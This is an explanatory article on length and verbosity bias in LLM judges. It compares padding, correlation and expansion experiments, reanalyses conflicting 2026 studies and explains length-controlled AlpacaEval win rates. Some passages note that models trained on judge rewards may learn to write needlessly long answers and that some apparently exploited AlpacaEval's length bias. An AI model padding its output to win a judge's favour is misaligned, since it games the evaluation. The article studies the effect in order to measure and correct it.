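# Do More Capable LLM Judges Care Less About Response Length and Irrelevant Text?

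## What does it mean for length or irrelevant text to sway an LLM judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates text, usually other language models' answers to a question. Some judges score one answer at a time, such as from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of declaring a tie. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also lists yes-or-no verdicts and multiple-choice selection, but research on length has mostly used pairwise judging.

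Suppose an LLM judge must choose between two answers to the question "Why does ice float on water?" Answer A is "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water", and answer B is "Ice floats because it is colder than the water beneath it". The judge receives the question, both answers and an instruction to compare them for accuracy, helpfulness and similar qualities. It writes a short explanation followed by a verdict, which here should be A. A judge that writes out its verdict like this is called a generative judge. A classifier reward model instead outputs only a single number for each answer.

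One of the two main uses of LLM judges is to rank models. The judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, and the model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Human experts could do this, but they are slow and expensive, and GPT-4 turned out to be a tolerable substitute. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons without ties, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%.

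The other use of an LLM judge is to supply the reward when developers train a model. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, put the cost of one GPT-4 verdict at about $0.05, a fifteenth of an earlier estimate for a human verdict. In the procedure they describe, a reward model first learns from the verdicts to score the chosen answer above the rejected one, and a language model then learns to write answers that score highly. If the judge favours longer answers, a ranking merely puts a model in the wrong place, but in training the reward model's scores will favour them too, and the language model may learn to write more than anyone needs.

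### Length, padding, information and distractors

Discussions of judges often fail to distinguish between several kinds of changes that make an answer longer. The table shows four ways of adding fifteen words to the ten-word answer A above.

| What the addition is | Text added after "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water." |
|---|---|
| Padding | In other words, liquid water is denser than ice, and that is why ice floats. |
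| Added information | Freezing locks the molecules into an open lattice that takes up about 9% more space. |
| Elaboration without information | This follows from a well-established principle of physics with deep and far-reaching consequences for nature. |
| Distractor | Penguins, incidentally, are birds that cannot fly, and most species live south of the equator. |

Length is the word count, which is 25 in every row. A judge that responded only to length would treat the four rows alike, though few readers would. Padding makes an answer longer without adding information. Elaboration is text that sounds substantive, whether or not it adds information. The elaboration in the table adds none, so it is also padding. The distinction matters because a judge may discount plain repetition but still be swayed by a sentence that sounds substantive.

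A distractor has no bearing on which answer is better, and it can appear outside the answers. In the CALM benchmark, a collection of bias tests for judges, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places it in the instruction around the answers, with a remark that the assistant behind one of them loves eating pasta. This leaves the length of both answers unchanged. The penguin sentence changes both length and relevance, so if it altered a verdict, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

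### When a preference for length is a bias

A judge that usually picks the longer answer may well be right, because longer answers are often more complete. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses this observation to explain win rates. It splits the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, which usually grows with length. It estimates information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

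Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write answers and to judge them. Answers written under a request for detail beat ordinary answers, which in turn beat concise ones. But when the same answer was pasted three times over, the tripled version won fewer than half of its comparisons with the single copy. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. A judge that favoured length itself should have preferred both. Tripling an answer is an extreme case, though, and a judge that rejects it might still accept repetition that is well paraphrased. The result also doesn't show that the preference for detail is harmless. When prompted for rich, relevant and logical detail, GPT-4 raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to about 70% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, and entropy does not measure how much of that detail a reader would have wanted.

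Saito and colleagues make a related point by comparing length bias to discrimination. A judge should ignore an author's gender or race when evaluating a text, but it should give some weight to the text's length, so treating long and short answers equally is the wrong goal. Length bias is therefore only the part of a judge's preference that quality doesn't justify.

Length can sway a judge towards longer or shorter answers, and a judge that marked down a complete answer for being long would also be biased. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the right verdict was a tie. Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer answer more often than the shorter by 44 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by 12 points, but this is weak evidence because it amounts to a margin of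 six verdicts. In 25 other pairs, Soumik mechanically cut one answer off, and all five judges picked the complete answer in 88 to 100% of cases. So a judge can prefer the shorter answer when the extra text is filler and still recognise when an answer is missing its ending.

A judge's verdicts alone cannot show how much of its preference is justified by quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a standard statistical model of comparisons. In that model, the chance that one answer beats another depends on the difference in their quality plus a bias term, which is a coefficient *c* times the difference in a visible feature such as elaboration. If elaborate answers win as though they were two points better than terse ones, they might be two points better, with *c* equal to zero, or no better, with *c* equal to two. Both explanations, and every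 split in between, predict exactly the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts does not help. Separating quality from bias requires outside information. A few answers whose quality people have already established can show whether a correction helps. An experimenter can also estimate *c* directly by presenting the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, which is the idea behind padding experiments.

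### How the problem came to notice in 2023

Zheng and colleagues ran the early padding test that later work cites most often. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and placed the rephrased items before the originals, so a five-item list became a ten-item list. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer better than the original. The default instruction already told judges not to let length influence them, but GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 still failed on nearly all of the answers, while GPT-4 failed on few. In one published example about the central dogma of molecular biology, Claude-v1 rated the padded answer as more in-depth, while GPT-4 identified the redundancy and chose the shorter answer.

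The idea is sound, since the content stays fixed while the length grows. But the evidence was thin, because the test used only 23 answers, all with the same kind of padding. In the published example, the headings of the repeated items contain the word "rephrased", which makes the padding easy to spot. GPT-4, the judge that did best, had also written the padding.

Saito and colleagues wanted to go beyond lists and to compare judges with people. They began with three creative writing tasks and 100 answers to each from one small model, Vicuna-7B. GPT-4 judged pairs of these answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a verdict only if it was the same both times. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The researchers acknowledged that the longer answers might simply have been better.

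Saito and colleagues therefore used HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people had marked the more helpful of two assistants. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people when they had chosen the longer text, but agreed much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. To measure this gap, Saito and colleagues took the judge's rate of disagreement with people when people preferred the shorter answer and subtracted its rate of disagreement when they preferred the longer one. A positive value indicates a bias towards longer answers, and a negative value a bias towards shorter ones. GPT-4 scored 0.328, meaning that it disagreed with people about 33 percentage points more often when they had picked the shorter text. GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

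This looks like early evidence that a better judge cares less about length, but the measure also depends on how often the judge agrees with people overall. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and a judge does too, but independently of their choices. The judge disagrees with them in 60% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter answer and 40% of the pairs where they preferred the longer one. The difference gives it a score of 0.2, although it favours length no more than they do. GPT-4's lower score may therefore partly reflect closer agreement with people on things other than length. People in this dataset also tended to prefer longer answers, so the human standard itself favours length. Both experiments tested judges from 2023, which are several generations behind those in use now.

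### Three senses of a more capable judge

When researchers call one judge more capable than another, they may mean that it has more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), that it belongs to a later generation, or that it is a reasoning judge, which works through a long chain of steps before naming a winner. Experiments can isolate these differences to different degrees. Families such as Qwen3 come in many sizes, which allows a fairly clean comparison of parameter counts. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the same small Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off.

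A finding about one sense of "more capable" may not hold for another. Saito and colleagues suspect that judges learned to prefer length from human feedback in which longer answers tended to win. If so, a larger model trained on the same data has the same pattern to learn from, and extra parameters need not remove the preference. A later generation usually has different data and feedback, and its developers may have worked against verbosity, so a change between generations could come from that effort and have little to do with capability. Having a judge reason before its verdict does not change its training. Reasoning gives the judge more opportunity to notice that a paragraph repeats the one before, but it might do little if the judge counts apparent thoroughness as a merit.

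Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared two of these routes. They tested Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive releases of another model, MiniMax M2 to M2.7, on four datasets. After correction for multiple tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters reliably improved accuracy, and only on two of the datasets. No MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before it. Because these releases are close together, the result does little to rule out gains over longer spans, but it is evidence against treating all upgrades as the same kind of change.

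Many comparisons mix different senses of "more capable". *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares two judges from 2024 benchmarks, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five models from 2026. Two of the judges cannot run without hidden reasoning, and developers have published the sizes of only some of the models. A difference between the older and newer groups might therefore come from size, training, reasoning, or all three together.

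### What could explain an apparent decline

Some recent measurements suggest that length now matters little. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdicts of 21 judges. No correlation reached 0.011, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper contrasts this with the 20 to 40% variance it attributes to the 2023 literature. Several explanations would fit such a drop, and more than one could be true.

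The simplest explanation is that judges have become better at weighing content and are no longer swayed by words that add nothing. If so, padding either answer should leave the verdict unchanged.

A judge that penalises padding can look as robust as one that ignores it. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 judges penalise padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded. CALM pads the worse of two answers, and Jayarao and colleagues in effect do the same by lengthening the rejected one. Both kinds of judge then choose the better answer. Their choices differ only when the better answer is padded, because the penalty can then make it lose.

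Judges may also have shifted to other features that tend to accompany length. Xu and colleagues found that when two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini always chose the elaborate one, but it penalized obvious filler. A test that used only crude filler would have missed the preference for elaborate answers.

Finally, the measurement may be at fault. A correlation between length and a judge's choices across ordinary answers does not hold quality fixed. If longer answers are often better, an unbiased judge should choose them somewhat more often, and the correlation should be above zero. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that the judge ignores length, or that it penalizes length enough to cancel the merits of longer answers. The correlation is also on a different scale from a failure rate on padded lists, so we learn little from comparing them about how far the effect has fallen.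 More generally, Yang and colleagues add that a score may change after a change of judge because the new judge is more capable, has a different bias, or does worse on one part of the benchmark, or because the software that extracts verdicts read its output differently.

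## How is sensitivity to length measured, and why do the results conflict?

Two studies from 2026 tested five of the same judges and got very different results about length. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions whose answers human experts had already compared. They found near-zero correlations and concluded that sensitivity to length had fallen substantially over the past two generations of models. Soumik used pairs of short and expanded answers, and three of the five judges favoured the longer one by a clear margin.

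| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) | Accuracy when one answer is cut short (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

Soumik's preference score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Without ties, a score of +0.40 means the judge chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs and the shorter one in 30%. The two studies differ on which judges are most sensitive to length. Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest correlation of the five judges, but in Soumik's test it had the strongest preference for the shorter answer.

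### Correlating length with verdicts

The cheapest method uses answers that already exist. For each pair, let *d* be the length of the first answer minus the length of the second, and let *v* be +1 if the first answer wins and −1 if the second wins. The Pearson correlation is then

*r* = average of (*d* − mean of *d*) × (*v* − mean of *v*), divided by (standard deviation of *d* × standard deviation of *v*).

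This measure is positive if longer answers tend to win. It requires no rewritten answers, and the answers it uses are like those judges see in practice. But natural answers of different lengths also differ in other ways. An extreme case is *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of collecting quality judgments from people. In its original data, the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of the human comparisons, so no analysis of those verdicts could distinguish a judge that counts words from one that recognises quality.

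A correlation of zero is therefore the wrong baseline when longer answers tend to be better, even slightly. Suppose the longer answer is better in 55% of pairs, and an unbiased judge always picks the better answer. If *d* records only which answer is longer, the correlation is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

One better baseline is how strongly human ratings correlate with length. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of judges that run on local hardware, correlates the number of characters in an answer with both human ratings and each judge's scores. If the two correlations are equal, the judge shows no more of a preference for length than people do. The study also calculates how well judge and human ratings agree after removing the part of each that length predicts. A large drop would mean that much of their agreement was related to length, but it could not show whether length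 was a good reason for either rating. The study therefore treats this as a robustness check and draws no causal conclusion.

Another approach splits the pairs by which answer people preferred. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which tests judges of answers about images, defines length bias as

accuracy when the preferred answer is longer − accuracy when the preferred answer is shorter.

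A judge that is right in 90% of pairs where the longer answer is better and 70% of pairs where the shorter answer is better scores 0.20. This measure is close to the one Saito and colleagues used in 2023, and it has a similar weakness. If the pairs where the shorter answer is better are harder, a judge unaffected by length will also score above zero.

The Pearson correlation also assumes that each extra word has the same effect. The human judgments in *JudgmentBench* give some reason to doubt this, because a larger gap in word count did not detectably raise the chance that people preferred the better output. That would fit judges who respond to which output is longer but pay little attention to how much longer it is. Their judgments would correlate more weakly with word count than with which output is longer.

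### Padding one answer and counting changed verdicts

In a padding experiment, a judge compares two answers, then compares them again after one has been padded, and the experimenter counts how often the verdict changes. Any natural difference in quality between the answers is present both times, so it cannot explain the changes.

Lukassen and colleagues ran this test on 500 pairs from the CALM benchmark of Ye and colleagues. Each pair holds two correct answers to a maths or science question, one of them less clear and coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had padded the worse answer under an instruction to add redundant sentences without new information. The analysis uses three quantities:

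- The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the padding.
- The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge receives the original prompt a second time.
- The excess is the consistency rate minus the robustness rate.

The robustness rate alone doesn't isolate the effect of padding, because language models sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 81% of its verdicts after the padding and 97% when it received the same prompt again. Its excess is 0.97 − 0.81 = 0.16, so the padding changed about 16 verdicts in 100 beyond those that change anyway. Qwen3.8-27B, a judge from 2026, kept 97% of its verdicts in both cases, so its excess is about zero.

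The choice of measure can reverse which of two judges looks more robust. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which output a probability for each option instead of text and hardly ever change their verdict by chance. The median model of this kind looked more robust than the median 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven bias tests when measured by the robustness rate, but in only three when measured by the excess.

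The excess has a small flaw of its own, because chance can undo the effect of the padding. Suppose padding alone would change 20 verdicts in 100, and chance changes 10 in 100. Chance then turns about 2 of the 20 changed verdicts back and changes about 8 of the other 80. The experimenter sees 18 + 8 = 26 changes after the padding and 10 on the repetition, which gives an excess of 0.16 where the true effect is 0.20. More generally, if *q* is the share of verdicts that the padding alone would change and chance acts independently of it,

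excess = *q* × (2 × consistency rate − 1).

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correction would raise 0.16 only to about 0.17. Chance and padding probably don't act independently, since both should mostly affect close decisions, but this only makes the excess understate the true effect more. The excess never overstates the effect, as long as chance changes verdicts as often on the padded prompts as on the repeated ones.

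An excess can also arise by chance. If padding has no effect, sending a padded prompt is like sending the original again, so it should not matter which answer is labeled "padded" and which "repeated". Lukassen and colleagues therefore swapped these labels at random 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data gave an excess as large as the real one. They call an effect a bias only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 0.05, which excludes effects too small to matter.

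Padding experiments confound length with everything else that the rewriting changes. In one example from Lukassen and colleagues, an answer about the price of a pen ends with the plain statement that the pen costs $1. After padding, it ends with "it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1". The padded version also sounds more certain, and some readers would find it less clear. A judge's verdict could change because of the added length or either of these differences.

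The result also depends on how close in quality the two answers were before padding, because padding is unlikely to overturn a verdict when one answer is plainly better. GPT-4o chose the better answer in 99% of the unpadded maths and science pairs, but in only 65% of a second set taken from data for preference training. The typed decision models give a probability with each verdict, which shows how sure they were. Across most of the tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of their verdicts with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. A judge could therefore show a low excess on easy pairs and a larger effect on close ones. It also matters whether the better or the worse answer was padded.

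### Pairing answers with expanded and truncated versions

Soumik removed the difference in quality between the answers being compared. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expanded version for each of 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. This test is far more sensitive than padding a pair in which one answer is clearly better, because a preference for length doesn't have to outweigh a difference in quality.

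The weak point is the assumption that the two versions are equally good. It is hard to expand 64 words to 178 without adding an example, a reason or a qualification that some readers would welcome. If the expansion also added headings or bullet points, the judges may have responded to those, since they mostly preferred markdown formatting to plain prose. Soumik notes that clumsy filler might instead make the longer answer worse, which would justify preferring the shorter one.

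Each of the 25 truncation pairs contains a thorough answer of about 485 words and a copy that a program cut at a sentence boundary to about 40% of that length. The high accuracies on these pairs rule out a blanket preference for short answers, but the judges could still prefer long ones, because the complete answer is always longer and a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 1.00.

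The two kinds of pairs are more informative together, because a judge that prefers longer answers should choose them in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B did. With only 50 pairs, though, the standard error of the preference score is up to 0.14, so the scores of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are indistinguishable from zero, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of +0.24 is borderline.

In a follow-up, *JudgmentBench* reversed the usual relation between length and quality by generating new outputs to a target word count. This separates length from quality better than natural pairs do, but *JudgmentBench* warns that generating and selecting texts for length may also change their quality. The same objection applies to any experiment that asks a model to write a longer or shorter version.

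### Are the near-zero correlations credible?

The correlations that Norman and colleagues found for their 21 judges range from 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini, with 18 of them below 0.005. These values are surprisingly small even if no judge is sensitive to length. With 2,391 pairs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√2391, or 0.02, which is larger than all 21 values. If every true correlation were zero, we would expect only about four of the 21 values to fall below 0.005. The judges often agree with one another, so their errors are related and such a cluster is less improbable, but it still needs an explanation. With a standard error of 0.02, the data also cannot support a claim as precise as "below 0.011", and Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

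A true correlation of zero would be odd unless longer answers in MT-Bench are no better on average. If they are better, 21 different models would each have to penalize length by almost exactly enough to offset the higher quality.

Dilution could explain part of the gap between the two studies. Most natural pairs have a winner for reasons unrelated to length, whereas Soumik's pairs were meant to have none. Suppose four in five natural pairs have such a winner, and in the rest the judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time, in line with Gemini 2.5 Pro's +0.40. The correlation between which answer is longer and which one wins would then be 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. So dilution could turn a strong preference into a weak correlation, but 0.08 is still more than 30 times the 0.0025 that Norman and colleagues found for this judge.

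There is a simple mistake that would explain the values. Norman and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. When the answers swap places, the length difference has to change its sign, because the first answer is now the other one. Suppose a 300-word answer competes with a 100-word answer, and the judge picks the longer one both times:

| Order | Length difference with the correct sign | Length difference without the change of sign | Verdict (+1 = first answer wins) |
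|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer first | +200 | +200 | +1 |
| Shorter answer first | −200 | +200 | −1 |

With the correct signs, the correlation between length difference and verdict is 1. If the difference stays at +200 in both rows, the same value is paired with one win and one loss. The correlation is then 0, and a judge that always chose the longer answer would appear indifferent to length.

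If this mistake was made, every pair with the same winner in both orders would cancel out, and only pairs whose winner changed with the order would contribute. Norman and colleagues report how often the winner changed on MT-Bench for 17 of the judges, with rates from 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B. With so few pairs left, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.004 to 0.009 (√(rate / 2,391)). The published values are roughly this size, which suggests the mistake was made but doesn't prove it. Norman and colleagues give the formula and mention the two orders, but they don't describe how the calculation combined them. They plan to release every verdict with the order of the answers, so anyone could then repeat the calculation.

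The researchers note that they gave all judges the same instructions for pairwise judging and switched off or restricted the built-in reasoning of models that have it. They warn that the result does not show that length bias is solved for other instructions or tasks. Soumik's data suggest that the instructions matter a good deal. When the prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's preference for the expanded answer rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from −0.12 to +0.06, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at +0.40.

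The size of the supposed decline also depends on the starting point. The share of variance that length explains is the square of the correlation. Norman and colleagues put that share at 20 to 40% for 2023, which would correspond to correlations of about 0.45 to 0.63. A correlation of 0.0103 would correspond to a share of about 0.01%. If both figures measured the same thing, the share would have fallen more than a thousandfold.

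A re-analysis of older MT-Bench data points to a much lower starting point. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted a statistical model in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends on the abilities of the two models that wrote them and on several biases of the judge. In simplified form,

chance that A wins = σ(ability of A − ability of B + other biases + *β* × length difference),

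where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the length variable is in standard deviations. They estimated *β* at 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268. Between two equally able models, an advantage of one standard deviation in length would thus raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%, or to somewhere between 51 and 57% given the uncertainty. As a correlation, this is roughly 0.08, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variance.

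This estimate does not directly contradict Norman and colleagues, because the verdicts came from GPT-4, not the newer judges. It is best read as a measure of where the decline began on this benchmark. It also isolates length less cleanly than Katoch and colleagues suggest when they conclude that GPT-4 preferred longer answers regardless of content. The statistical model adjusts for the average ability of each answer's writer, but not for the quality of the individual answer. If an LLM's longer answers are also its better ones, part of *β* reflects quality.

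*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) finds much larger effects among LLM judges that rank medical answers. It compares answers to the same question under the same judge, adjusting for each answer's position and the model that wrote it. On a set of medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better (95% interval 1.20 to 1.43). For medical conversations, the difference was 1.66 places with two turns and 3.00 with six. It is unclear whether this is bias, since a longer medical answer may cover more of what a doctor would want to know. But the study still finds a strong relation between length and verdicts on natural answers in 2026, which makes the near-zero values for 21 judges on MT-Bench harder to take at face value.

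### How a scoring error reversed Soumik's conclusion

The first version of Soumik's paper concluded that all five judges preferred shorter answers, with scores from −0.20 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.76 for Claude Sonnet 4. Each score was the share of verdicts for slot A minus the share for slot B, assuming that slot A held the longer answer. It did in only 34 of the 50 pairs. In the other 16, the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the base answer, so a vote for the longer answer counted as a vote for the shorter one. The corrected version assigns each verdict to the answer that is actually longer. Three of the five scores changed from negative to clearly positive, so the conclusion that all five judges prefer shorter answers no longer holds.

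The two versions together reveal something that neither score shows alone. Let *x* be the number of verdicts for the longer answer minus the number for the shorter one in the 34 pairs, and *y* the same difference in the 16 pairs. The first version in effect calculated (*x* − *y*)/50 and the corrected one (*x* + *y*)/50. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, *x* − *y* is −12 and *x* + *y* is 20, which gives *x* = 4 and *y* = 16. The same calculation works for the other judges:

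| Judge | First version | Corrected version | Margin for the longer answer in the 34 pairs | Margin for the longer answer in the 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | +6 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | −3 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | −7 | +5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −22 | +16 |

This reconstruction assumes that the judges' verdicts were the same in both versions, which Soumik does not state. The numbers fit this assumption well for four of the judges, since three reach the maximum possible margin of 16 in the last column and the fourth reaches 15. They fit less well for GPT-4o, so its row is less reliable.

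If the reconstruction is right, most of the apparent preference for length comes from the 16 pairs in which the expansion failed. When a model is asked to expand an answer and returns a shorter one, that answer may well be cut off or otherwise faulty. Soumik does not describe these answers. If they were faulty, the judges had good reason to choose the longer answer in each pair, as they had in the truncation pairs. A general preference for slot B is an unlikely cause, because the first version found almost no position bias when both slots held the same answer.

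In the 34 pairs that worked as intended, Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the longer answer by six and four verdicts respectively, differences that chance could easily produce. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by 22 verdicts, a much stronger preference than its corrected score of −0.12 suggests. On these counts, the conflict with Norman and colleagues would largely disappear for the Gemini models and Llama, but it would grow for Claude Sonnet 4, which would appear to penalise length. Scoring the 34 pairs separately would settle the matter without new verdicts, because Soumik has released the dataset and the individual results.

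## What does a length-controlled win rate correct?

A length-controlled win rate corrects for the effect of answer length on a judge's verdicts. It uses regression to estimate how often a model would beat the baseline if both had written equally long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for AlpacaEval, where models could rise in the ranking by writing longer answers.

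### How a model could win by writing more

AlpacaEval gives the same 805 instructions to the evaluated model and a fixed baseline, which was GPT-4 Turbo in the version Dubois and colleagues studied. A judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, reads both answers in random order and outputs a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

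AlpacaEval's developers knew from the start that its judge favoured longer answers, but they didn't correct for this because people had shown similar preferences in the data they analysed. That was defensible for a tool meant to help develop one model, but once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to make their models write more. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) cites an early comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. That count reflects variety as well as length.

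To test how easily a model could exploit this, Dubois and colleagues changed only the prompt. They asked models either to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail.

### The regression

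Dubois and colleagues assume that a verdict depends on which model wrote the answer, how its length compares with the baseline's, and how difficult the instruction is. For one evaluated model and one instruction, the regression is

chance that the model's answer wins = σ(*θ* + *φ* × tanh(*d* / *s*) + *ψ* × *γ*),

where σ is again the logistic function. The three terms inside the brackets are:

- **Model:** *θ* is the evaluated model's general strength minus the baseline's.
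- **Length:** *d* is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh squashes the result to between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length matters less. The length coefficient *φ* gives the size and direction of the effect.
- **Instruction:** *γ* is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline, and *ψ* is the difference in how strongly the two models' results depend on it.

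To obtain the corrected rate, Dubois and colleagues set *d* to zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over all instructions of σ(*θ* + *ψ* × *γ*).

As with an ordinary win rate, the baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 70% against another, the second scores 30% against the first. Dividing a win rate by answer length would usually break both rules.

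A joint regression over all models first estimates each instruction's difficulty, with *ψ* fixed at 1. A separate regression for each model then estimates its *θ*, *φ* and *ψ*, so adding a new model leaves the old scores unchanged.

Each model has its own *φ*, so the coefficient depends on both the judge and the model. It measures whether the judge favours the model more on instructions where the model's answers are relatively long. The regression can estimate this only if the length difference varies between instructions. If a model always wrote about 200 words more than the baseline, the regression could not separate the benefit of the extra words from the model's skill.

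### A worked example

Suppose two models are equally good, so *θ* and *ψ* are zero, and the first model's answer is one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, a length coefficient of 0.6 gives the longer answer a σ(0.6 × 0.76) = σ(0.46), or about 61%, chance of winning. A coefficient of −0.4 gives it a σ(−0.30), or about 42%, chance. Setting the length difference to zero makes the chance σ(0) = 50% in both cases.

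| Length coefficient | Half a standard deviation longer | One standard deviation longer | Two standard deviations longer | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 57% | 61% | 64% | 50% |
| −0.4 | 45% | 42% | 40% | 50% |

The method works equally well whether a judge favours or penalises length, which is useful because some newer judges seem to penalise padding.

The correction needs a coefficient fitted to the current judge, so a change of judge requires a new fit even if the answers stay the same. Suppose two models are equally good, and a benchmark applies the 0.6 from an old judge to verdicts from a new judge whose true coefficient is −0.4. The new judge's length term for the longer answer is −0.30, and the outdated correction subtracts another 0.46. This gives σ(−0.76), or about 32%, which is further from 50% than the raw 42%.

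### What the correction changed on AlpacaEval

The correction greatly reduced the effect of the two prompts on win rates (in %):

| Evaluated model | Concise answers: raw / corrected | Ordinary answers: raw / corrected | Detailed answers: raw / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
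| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |

Dubois and colleagues measure gameability as the standard deviation of a model's win rate across the three prompts, scaled to make models comparable. Length control reduced it from about 25% to 10%. The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still gained five points when asked for detail. That gain could be leftover length bias, or the detailed answers could really have been better.

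The GPT-4 Turbo figures also give a rough estimate of its length coefficients. For the detailed answers, moving from 51.6% to 64.3% takes an increase of about 0.52 inside the brackets. Since tanh never exceeds 1, *φ* must have been at least about 0.5. The same calculation for the concise answers gives at least 0.9. These are approximations because they treat an average over 805 instructions as a single comparison, but they suggest that the worked example's 0.6 is realistic for a judge of that time.

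Length control also changed the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A Mistral-based model from Snorkel, with answers 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight. Open models trained on preference data fell the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias, though such training can also lengthen answers even when developers aren't targeting a particular benchmark.

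As an external check, they used Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 with length control. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so chance remains a plausible explanation. The correlation also depends on which models are compared. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of only 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval across 20 models.

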